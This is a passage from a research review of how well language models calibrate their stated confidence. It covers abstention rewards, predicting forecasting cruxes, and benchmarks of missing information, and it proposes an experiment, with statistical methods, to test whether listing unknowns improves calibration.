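When a model lists what it does not know, it writes many words of doubt just before stating its confidence. If such words affect confidence by themselves, a list of irrelevant gaps could lower it as much as a list of important ones. But the experiment did not include a listing prompt, and the effects it measured varied too much between models to predict what a list would do.

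### Rewards for answering "I don't know"

A prompt can also invite a model to withhold an answer. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines this invitation with stated rewards and principles about humility. Its prompt gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and asks for a confidence figure with each answer. Its five principles include treating topics "with respect and humility" and making no assumptions without evidence. The points appear only in the prompt and are not used to train the model.

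These rewards imply a cutoff. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right expects $p - (1-p)$ points for giving it, so answering is better than abstaining when

$$2p - 1 > 0.4, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.7 .$$

After answering "I don't know", the model still has to give its best guess. Scoring these guesses shows how many errors the model avoided by abstaining and how many right answers it lost. Abstaining at random would remove equal shares of its errors and its right answers.

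The main test used questions mostly about obscure facts. The table compares I-CALM with a prompt that only permits "I don't know" and with a confidence cutoff. For the cutoff, the model stated its confidence without seeing the rewards or principles, and the researchers withheld its least confident answers until as many answers remained as under I-CALM. In the AUROC column, an answer counts as high confidence and an abstention as low.

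| Model and method | Questions answered | Errors avoided | Right answers lost | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, permission only | 29.0% | 87.7% | 53.2% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, confidence cutoff | 56.4% | 66.0% | 17.8% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 63.6% | 19.2% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, permission only | 70.4% | 47.0% | 16.4% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, confidence cutoff | 70.6% | 47.6% | 14.8% | 0.66 |
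| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6% | 50.1% | 12.1% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3-8B, permission only | 0.2% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3-8B, confidence cutoff | 44.7% | 63.6% | 36.1% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3-8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 68.5% | 19.5% | 0.75 |

Simply permitting Llama to admit ignorance made it abstain on almost everything. GPT-5 mini was much more selective under I-CALM, withholding about 350 wrong answers and 86 right ones per 1,000 questions, or roughly four errors avoided for each right answer lost.

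I-CALM beat the confidence cutoff clearly on Llama and slightly on Gemini. The cutoff did slightly better on GPT-5 mini, so that model's ordinary confidence figures were at least as good as I-CALM at picking out errors. I-CALM still improved GPT-5 mini's calibration, lowering its ECE from 0.172 to 0.104 over all questions.

The researchers also removed parts of the prompt to test what each contributed. Without the principles, GPT-5 mini answered 68% of the questions instead of 56%, and AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Its calibration barely changed. The principles may have improved the model's judgement or just made it more cautious. With only two levels of confidence, AUROC can change when a model moves its cutoff, even if it ranks its answers as before. Across all the prompt versions tested on GPT-5 mini, the error rate among its answers fell along nearly the same curve as abstention rose,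 which fits the explanation that the principles just made it more cautious.

Results were weaker on SimpleQA Verified, a harder set of factual questions. GPT-5 mini withheld 27.6% of its wrong answers and 16.8% of its right ones, for an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for the confidence cutoff.

The models also don't seem to use the stated rewards to calculate when to answer. In a test of GPT-5 mini, apparently without the principles, the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. The model should have answered only when it was more than 99.4% sure, but the share of errors it avoided only changed from 48.1% to 47.4%. Raising the reward for "I don't know" to 40 points had a much larger effect. No answer could earn more than 1 point, so the model should have stopped answering, but it still gave about two-thirds of the answers it would have got right.

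## Whether models name the unknowns that matter

Listing unknowns can show a model which answers to doubt only if those answers depend on the listed unknowns. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* tested whether models can name such unknowns for forecasts of basketball games and world events. It defines a *crux* as a factual question that a model answers differently across repeated forecasts of the same event, and whose answer could change the conclusion. For example, how much a rival's bankruptcy matters to an airline is a crux if the forecasts differ over it, but the airline's cash position isn't one if every forecast assumes it has enough cash.

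### Three ways to find a crux

The researchers compared three methods:

1. Ask a model in advance what its forecasts will disagree about.
2. Have it write one forecast, then extract the factual claims on which that forecast depends.
3. Have it write many forecasts, compare every pair, and extract the factual questions on which the two take different sides.

The third method is the standard for the other two because it starts from actual disagreements. It compares forecasts even when they reach the same conclusion, since their reasoning can differ.

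The basketball test used 59 games from the 2026 American college tournament. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, wrote nine forecasts for each game, each using one of the three scouting reports on each team. It also predicted the cruxes after reading all six reports. The other test used 15 events from the forecasting platform Metaculus. GPT-5 nano searched the web and wrote about 30 forecasts for each event, and the larger GPT-5.4 predicted the cruxes from the question text alone.

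### Grouping the questions and shuffling the labels

Two lists can word the same question differently, so the researchers drew 25 cruxes from each list and had a small model score every pair for whether settling one would settle the other. For example, whether oil demand will peak within a decade counts as the same question as whether it will keep rising throughout that time. A clustering program then grouped the matching cruxes, and the researchers counted the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists.

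This share is hard to interpret by itself, because a crux that matches no other sits alone in its group and can never be shared. The researchers therefore kept the groups fixed and shuffled the labels that showed which list each crux came from. With 25 cruxes from each list, a group of $c$ cruxes ends up with both labels with probability

$$1 - 2\binom{25}{c}\Big/\binom{50}{c} ,$$

which is 0 for a single crux, 51% for a pair and 95% for a group of five.

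| Cruxes compared with those from many forecasts | Shared groups | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball, named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| Basketball, from one forecast | 18.8% | 25.1% |
| Metaculus, named in advance | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Metaculus, from one forecast | 48.5% | 44.0% |

The cruxes named in advance scored below the shuffled figure in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events. A score below that figure means that the two lists cover different things, though each question on the predicted list may still be sensible. Suppose one list has 25 versions of a question about free throws and the other has 25 versions of a question about turnovers. The questions form two groups, and neither group contains questions from both lists. Shuffling the labels would almost certainly put both labels in each group, so the shuffled figure doesn't represent a model guessing at random.

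A second score, which is easier to interpret, is the share of cruxes from many forecasts that were in a group with at least one predicted crux. In basketball, it was only 23.2%. The Metaculus groups were very broad, with about five per event compared with about 20 per basketball game. The score there was 75.2%, so the predictions touched on most of the broad topics, but shuffling would have given 95.2%.

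Writing one forecast first made the search for cruxes more efficient. A single basketball forecast yielded about 12 cruxes, which covered 28.6% of those from the other forecasts, while 25 cruxes named in advance covered 25.7%. This suggests that a listing prompt might work better after a draft answer than before one. Nobody has tested that here, and a visible draft has a drawback, since models tend to be too confident in answers that appear to be their own.

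### The Frontier Airlines forecasts

One Metaculus question was whether the parent company of Frontier, an American budget airline, would file for bankruptcy before May 2026. The predicted cruxes and those from many forecasts shared only 8.3% of their groups. Both lists included cash, debts coming due and demand for air travel. The predicted cruxes were general, such as whether Frontier would keep enough cash to avoid filing. The forecasts also differed on specific facts from their web searches, such as the restructuring of Spirit, a rival airline, and Frontier's Altman Z-score, a measure of bankruptcy risk.

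GPT-5.4 didn't have access to those search results, but it could have generated a question about the Z-score without having its value. If it had learned that such scores predict bankruptcy, the score was a retrievable unknown.

Looking for disagreement between forecasts can also miss serious mistakes. One forecast, written on 1 March, twice included as evidence the claim that Frontier had not filed for bankruptcy by 1 May, which could not yet be known. Without those two entries, the published calculation would have given an intermediate estimate of 83% instead of 8%. Comparing forecasts would expose this mistake only if some of the others avoided it.

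### Vague questions and other models

The predicted cruxes were vaguer than the cruxes from many forecasts. In basketball, 32% of the predicted cruxes stated a specific value, such as a turnover rate, compared with 91% of the others. The matching model might therefore have failed to match questions about the same thing.

When the researchers asked for specific cruxes, 97% of the predictions stated a value. The gap between the shuffled and actual figures shrank from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but only because the shuffled figure fell, while the share of groups in common stayed at about 17%. Rewriting the cruxes from many forecasts to be vaguer didn't close the gap, and neither did matching cruxes by the evidence behind them. Vagueness may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

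The matching itself is less certain. The researchers checked it against another language model's judgements of 2,000 pairs of basketball cruxes, but never against people's. That model found only three matches between the two lists, too few to show how well the method detects matches. But it found 31 among a similar number of pairs from within a single list. This contrast is evidence that the lists differ, and it doesn't depend on the matching model.

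The gap also appeared when other models forecast the basketball games and predicted the cruxes:

| Model | Cruxes per list | Shared groups | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25 | 38.3% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 12 | 11.5% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 12 | 14.4% | 30.3% |

Models were only about a point better at predicting the cruxes of their own forecasts than the cruxes of another model's. They seem to have little advantage in predicting where their own reasoning will vary.

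### Disagreements that aren't unknowns

These results are weaker evidence about listing prompts than they appear. One crux from the basketball forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. The model that predicted the cruxes had been given a scouting report with that figure, so there was no reason for it to list the number as unknown. Some forecasts may have disagreed simply because they were based on different reports.

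Conversely, if every forecaster recognizes that a key player's injury is uncertain and allows for it in the same way, the injury isn't a crux, but it belongs on any good list of unknowns.

The test also counted every crux equally, so the cruxes the models missed may have been mostly trivial. The predictors with full information were fairly small models, and GPT-5.4, which predicted cruxes for Metaculus, lacked the search results. A second set of predictions moved the Metaculus gap by about ten points, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Most importantly, the experiment did not measure calibration, so it can't show whether a model that named more of its cruxes would state better probabilities.

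### Questions that move a prediction market

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measured importance directly. Eight models received 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with up to ten news articles on each, and for every question each model proposed one yes-or-no crux that should be settled within a window of at most 30 days. Here a crux is any question whose answer should change the forecast, whether or not a model's own forecasts disagree about it.

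Another model searched the news to determine the answer to each crux and when it became known. The researchers then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that moment, $p$, with its average in the 24 hours after, $p'$. The score is

$$p'\log_2\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\log_2\frac{1-p'}{1-p} ,$$

measured in bits. It is zero if the price doesn't move, and it grows with the size of the move in either direction. A crux whose answer couldn't be determined scored zero.

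The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. A moment picked at random from the window would have scored 0.007 on average, and the best moment, chosen in hindsight, would have scored 0.129. A single move from 50% to about 57% scores 0.016, and one from 50% to 55% scores 0.007. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also beat random timing significantly, but the other five models did not. The tests weren't corrected for comparing eight models, so even these three small advantages are uncertain.

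Small differences in wording had a large effect on scores. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, one market asked whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude asked whether police would identify or arrest a suspect. Two arrests pushed the market price from about 24% to 43%, and Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1 asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, after the market had already reacted, and its question scored 0.002 bits. Both models had found the right unknown, so the score partly measures how well a model picks the moment when news will arrive.

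Another reason the method may undervalue good cruxes is that it scores only the market's change around the final day. About 64% of the cruxes ended in "no" because nothing happened before the deadline, and the market may have adjusted to that gradually over the month.

To test whether the cruxes were useful, Dai and colleagues also told three other models how each crux had turned out and asked them to forecast the original question. With Claude's cruxes, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176 and AUROC rose from 0.690 to 0.730. Cruxes from all eight models improved the Brier score, but not all of them improved AUROC. GPT-5.4's cruxes improved the Brier score only modestly and did not improve AUROC, possibly because many were about public statements rather than concrete actions.

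The forecasters in this test received answers that became known only after the forecast date. A model that only lists an unknown doesn't have the answer, and *CruxBench* did not test whether naming a good crux improves the calibration of the model's own confidence.

Across all eight models, the answer to 32.4% of cruxes was "yes" when the main event happened, compared with 29.5% when it didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison could understate how useful the cruxes were, because it assumes that "yes" always makes the event more likely. If "yes" makes some events more likely and others less likely, the two kinds of crux can cancel out.

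Disagreements between forecasts become more useful when a model can investigate them. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a supervising model read ten forecasts of the same event, identified their disagreements, and searched for evidence about them. This method had a Brier score of 0.1125, the lowest among the methods compared for combining forecasts. Some of that advantage may come from the extra searching rather than finding the right disagreements.

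### Problems with known gaps

In real forecasts, nobody knows exactly which missing facts matter. Researchers can instead remove facts from problems that have a definite answer, so they know what is missing. *QuestBench* removed one fact from each problem and had models choose which question to ask from several options. The models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning. They struggled to find the right question even when they could solve the complete problem.

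*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to problems with several missing facts. Suppose a model is told only that an animal can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Knowing whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers would be enough to identify any of the four. A good list of unknowns would include those three facts but not the animal's colour.

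The models recognised that information was missing but underestimated how much. On logic problems with two missing facts, their estimates were too low about four times as often as they were too high. They also had trouble naming the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer, and telling them its size helped only slightly. They solved the logic problems correctly once they had the missing facts, so their difficulty was in identifying which facts they needed.

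Models often overlook gaps when they aren't prompted to list what they don't know. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) gave research agents requests that left out important details, without warning them. Every agent's most common response was to answer without acknowledging the gap. When agents did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on, which didn't reliably improve the answer. A listing prompt could make such agents look for gaps, but it wouldn't ensure that they found the ones that matter.

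A model can answer correctly even when it lacks relevant information. Huang and colleagues note that on one medical benchmark, a model answered 60% to 70% of cases correctly from the incomplete initial information. A model that sharply lowered its confidence whenever it identified a missing test result would be underconfident on many of those cases. Models also have to assess whether the missing result could change the diagnosis.

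## How to test whether a list informs or only lowers confidence

A search in December 2026 found no published test on language models of the prompt that Walters and colleagues gave people. Michael and colleagues cite the human experiments but only suggest that prompts for reflection and self-criticism might help models too. The experiment wouldn't be hard to run. It requires a model, one or two thousand questions with known answers, and enough control prompts to rule out other reasons for a fall in confidence.

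### Answers first, confidence second

If a prompt asks for an answer and a confidence figure together, a list can change both. To separate the two effects, a tester can have the model answer every question once with a plain prompt and mark the answers. The tester can then make each confidence request in a new session, supplying the question and the model's answer.

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses a prompt that shows the model its own answer and several other candidates, and allows it to output only a number between 0 and 1. A listing experiment should leave out the other candidates, because rival answers can lower confidence by themselves. It should also put the answer in the user's message and ask about "the answer" rather than "your answer", which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest as a remedy for ownership bias.

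Accuracy is then identical under every prompt, so any difference in the scores comes from confidence. However, this design can't detect whether a list helps a model find better answers. That would need a separate test.

Using fixed answers also lets an evaluator rule out question difficulty as the explanation. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of measuring confidence and found that most gave steady figures when only the wording of a prompt or answer changed, but distinguished poorly between answers with different meanings. An evaluator can check for this by sampling several answers to each question, keeping the questions that received both a right and a wrong answer, and asking the model for its confidence in one of each. The score is how often the right answer gets the higher figure, with ties counted as half. Both answers are to the same question, so knowing which questions are hard can't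 raise the score.

### Six requests for confidence

The listing prompt can stay close to the human one and ask for two unknowns. The other five requests each remove something from it.

| Request | What comes before the confidence figure | If the list's content informs | If the list only causes hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | Lower AUROC than with the list | Same AUROC as with the list, higher confidence |
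| Listing | Two unknowns about the question | AUROC rises | Confidence falls, AUROC doesn't change |
| Known facts | Two relevant facts | Lower AUROC than with the list | Same AUROC as with the list, higher confidence |
| Filler | A neutral passage as long as the list | Same as plain | Same as plain |
| "Be less confident" | Only that instruction | Confidence falls, AUROC stays at the plain level | Same as with the list |
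| Borrowed unknowns | Two unknowns from another question | AUROC stays at the plain level | Same as with the list |

Some results would fit neither column. If listing known facts raises AUROC as much as listing unknowns, the benefit comes from thinking about the question rather than from noticing gaps. If filler lowers confidence as much as the list does, the extra text may be causing the drop. A list can also both inform and cause hedging, so that AUROC rises but average confidence drops too far.

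The filler should match the list in form as well as length. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) used this kind of control when it inserted confidence tags into the reasoning of four models. The high- and low-confidence tags had the same format, so the interruption alone could not explain a difference in how often models corrected themselves.

The instruction to be less confident is needed because a model's stated confidence can change without the model reassessing its answer. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers adjusted models' internal activity only while the models were stating their confidence, not while they were solving the problem, and the stated confidence rose and fell roughly in line with the adjustment. For a fair comparison, the instruction should lower average confidence about as much as the list does,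 which can be arranged by tuning its wording on questions not used in the test.

In the test with borrowed unknowns, the model writes all its lists in advance. The tester then pastes either the question's own list or one from another question into the same prompt, so that the two conditions differ only in whether the list belongs to the question. The borrowed list should come from the same topic, since a model asked about atomic weights could easily disregard unknowns about a film. If the borrowed list improves calibration as much as the real one, the real list has probably only signaled that the topic is hard or hinted that the model should lower its confidence.

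*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) used a similar control in training, by shuffling the confidence targets. On one test, the model trained on shuffled targets mostly wrote long explanations, and only 66 of its 498 responses were usable. A control that breaks the output format isn't a fair comparison, so the results should include how many usable figures each request produced. The test should also use several wordings of each request. If two wordings of the plain request produce results that differ as much as those of the plain and listing requests, the test hasn't shown that listing has an effect.

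### Recalibrated plain confidence as the standard to beat

Since recalibration can lower confidence without a list, the listing prompt should have to beat recalibrated plain confidence. Platt scaling, which Kaddour and colleagues applied to GPT's patch reviews, can also work on the log-odds, or logit, of each figure $p$:

$$p' = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

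Changing $b$ moves all the figures up or down, and changing $a$ spreads them out or brings them closer together. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the figures stay the same. The logit is infinite at 0% and 100%, so the test uses 0.5% and 99.5% instead, which keeps the figures in the same order if the model gives whole percentages.

Fit $a$ and $b$ on half the questions and apply them to the other half, then swap the halves. Calculate AUROC within each half, because the two fitted formulas may differ slightly, which could change how answers from different halves rank against each other.

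If $a$ is positive, Platt scaling can't change AUROC, because it preserves the order of the figures and keeps equal figures equal. The logit increases with $p$, multiplying by a positive $a$ and adding $b$ preserves the order, and $\sigma$ is an increasing function. If $a$ were zero, every answer would tie, and if it were negative, the order would reverse.

With $a = 1$ and $b = -\ln 6$, for example, the formula divides the odds by six. Confidence of 95% falls 19 points to 76%, 90% falls 30 points to 60%, and 80% falls 40 points to 40%. If most right answers started at 95% and most wrong ones at 80%, confidence would fall much further on the wrong answers, even though the list had added no information about which answers were wrong. A larger percentage-point fall on wrong answers therefore shows that a list informs only if plain confidence was about the same on right and wrong answers.

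Recalibration is a demanding standard. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026), models rated texts for qualities such as politeness, and a rating counted as right if it was close enough to people's ratings. Platt scaling cut the average ECE of GPT-5-mini's stated confidence from 0.533 to 0.031 and its Brier score from 0.485 to 0.157.

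Wang and colleagues object that the new figures bunch together near the overall success rate, and they prefer temperature scaling because it preserves the ranking. Platt scaling with a positive slope also preserves the ranking, and it leaves resolution in Murphy's sense unchanged because it only relabels the same groups of answers. Temperature scaling left GPT-5-mini with a Brier score of 0.249, much worse than Platt scaling did. It can lower 90% towards 50% but never below, because it has no equivalent of $b$, and that isn't enough for a model that is usually wrong.

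The guarantee about AUROC applies only when each answer has a single confidence figure. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), temperature scaling of GPT-4.1's internal probabilities lowered AUROC from 0.644 to 0.623. The researchers presumably rescaled the probabilities of all the options together, which can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence.

Recalibrating the listing figures in the same way before comparing Brier scores makes the remaining difference mostly one of resolution. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) want every benchmark to report calibration measures such as ECE and the Brier score alongside accuracy. This experiment also needs AUROC, because hedging can improve both ECE and the Brier score.

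### Ties and finer numbers

AUROC can also rise when the listed unknowns contribute nothing, because models often give many answers the same confidence. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that, for each of six models, the three most common confidence values covered between 78% and 92% of responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence on 68.4% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. Breaking these ties at random would leave AUROC the same on average. But if the model has any information about which answers are weaker, a prompt that moves it off its usual number can bring that information out and raise AUROC.

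A bare request for caution can have this effect. In *SteerConf*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5 to be very cautious and "assign low confidence to most of your answers". Without that instruction, the model had given 100% confidence to answers on an object-counting test that were right about half the time, and its AUROC was about 0.50. With the instruction, AUROC improved by 29% and ECE by 16%. The model answered the questions again under the new prompt, so some of the improvement may come from different answers. Still, if a listing prompt were tested only against the plain request, a similar gain from caution alone could be mistaken for an effect of the list.

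Ties also make AUROC fragile. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.527 to 0.683, which depended on the 3% to 13% of responses below the top confidence score. More confidence levels don't guarantee a better ranking, though. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), combining several signals produced more distinct levels in 22 of 25 comparisons but did not improve the ranking.

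The best protection is to give every request the same chance to produce finely graded confidence figures. The tester should make both the plain request and the list request five times, average the results for each, and use the same scale throughout. When Dai and Wang changed only the scale, from 0–100 to 0–20, all seven models they compared became better at judging their own answers, by a measure designed to allow for differences in accuracy. The tester should also report how many distinct figures each request produced and what share of pairs were tied.

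### Questions where confidence should stay high

The test should include questions on which the model is underconfident, because lowering its confidence there can only make its average error worse. Michael and colleagues found underconfidence on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Their LifeEval test is especially useful. A model guesses how long someone of a given sex and minimum age will live, then states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Life tables supply the true probability. On average, the models were overconfident for the one-year range (34.2% confidence against a true probability of 9.6%) and underconfident for the 20-year range (80.5% against 92.0%).

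A list for these questions would probably mention the person's health or smoking habits, which are unknown. The life tables already average over both, so listing them doesn't justify confidence below 92%. A model that lowers its confidence at 20 years as readily as at one year is hedging. Newer models may be underconfident on different questions, so a tester would need to identify those on a separate sample, as Walters and colleagues did with their topics.

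Pairs of complete and incomplete questions test more directly whether a list informs or only lowers confidence. *When Confidence Fails* varied only the warning attached to each medical question, which isolates the effect of wording. A test of listing also needs to keep the request the same and remove one fact from the question.

Suppose a shop sells equal numbers of large boxes with 12 pencils and small boxes with 10. In the complete question, Maya picks a box at random, gets a large one, and gives away five pencils, so she has seven left. The incomplete question leaves out the size of her box. The right confidence in "seven" is 100% for the complete question and 50% for the incomplete one.

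An evaluator can ask the model how confident it is in "seven" on the complete and incomplete versions of the question, with and without a list. If the list lowers confidence from 95% to 90% on complete questions and from 85% to 55% on incomplete ones, the model has responded to the missing information. If confidence falls by 15 points on both, the list has probably only made the model more cautious. A third version that leaves out an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the pencils, shows whether the model reacts to any shortening of the question.

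### Supplying the missing fact

Even if confidence moves in the right direction, the listed unknowns may not be the reason. A tester can check this by looking up one of them, adding the finding to the question, and asking the model again how confident it is in its original answer. In a separate session, the tester can let the model answer from scratch with the new fact.

If the missing fact mattered, the model should be right more often once it has that fact. Its confidence in its original answer should rise where that answer was right and fall where it was wrong. If neither accuracy nor confidence changes, the model probably listed something irrelevant, like the size of the can in the question about green beans, or couldn't use the fact. The test should include a true but irrelevant fact as a control, because extra information may make a model more confident even when it's irrelevant.

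*Calibration of Structured Ignorance Certificates for Diagnosing Unknown Unknowns in Reasoning Models* (2026) trained a model to explain why it can't answer a question and to write a search query for the missing information. Such queries could automate looking it up. But the training was on unanswerable questions, so it doesn't test whether naming a gap improves calibration on questions a model can answer.

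The same procedure can estimate how far confidence ought to fall. If a missing fact has possible values $j$, each with probability $q_j$, and confidence in the answer would be $c_j$ after learning that value, then confidence beforehand should be

$$c = \sum_j q_j c_j .$$

Suppose a model assigns equal probability to a Lancer being a sedan or an SUV. Its confidence in its answer about engine size would be 90% in one case and 50% in the other, so it should now be 70%. If its stated confidence was 90% before it made a list and 70% afterwards, the list corrected an oversight. If it fell to 40%, the list lowered it too far. This test checks only whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, and they could all be wrong.

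### How many questions

AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so its precision depends on having enough of both. For an AUROC of $A$ with $R$ right and $W$ wrong answers, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (R-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (W-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{R\,W}} ,$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. $Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random right answers both have higher confidence than one random wrong answer. $Q_2$ approximates the chance that one right answer beats two wrong ones.

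With 30 right and 70 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.063 and a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.72, which includes 0.50, the value expected by chance. With 300 right and 700 wrong, the standard error is about 0.020 and the interval runs from 0.56 to 0.64.

What matters here is the difference between two prompts. Because they rate the same answers, their errors partly cancel, as *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) showed for diagnostic tests on the same patients. If $r$ is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates, then

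$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2} .$$

The smallest difference worth detecting is a matter of judgement. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) set it at 0.05 in advance for a related comparison. If 30% of answers are right and $r$ is 0, the experiment needs about 2,500 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.60 to 0.65. It needs about 1,500 if $r$ is 0.4 and 500 if $r$ is 0.8. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* found a difference of 0.025 between two confidence signals, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.08, using 296 right and 258 wrong answers. This implies that $r$ was roughly 0.4 in that study. Two figures stated by the same model may well be more strongly correlated.

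A paired bootstrap avoids having to guess $r$ in the final analysis. It resamples the questions with replacement, recalculates both AUROCs on the same sample, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval. The bootstrap should resample whole questions rather than individual runs, because five confidence figures for one answer are not independent. It also helps to name the main comparison in advance, ideally the question's own unknowns against borrowed ones, since six requests allow 15 pairwise comparisons and some will look promising by chance.

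With only 100 questions and a correlation of 0.4, a list would have to raise AUROC by about 0.19 for the experiment to have the same 80% chance of detecting the gain. Few prompts tested so far have come close to that, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a useful effect.
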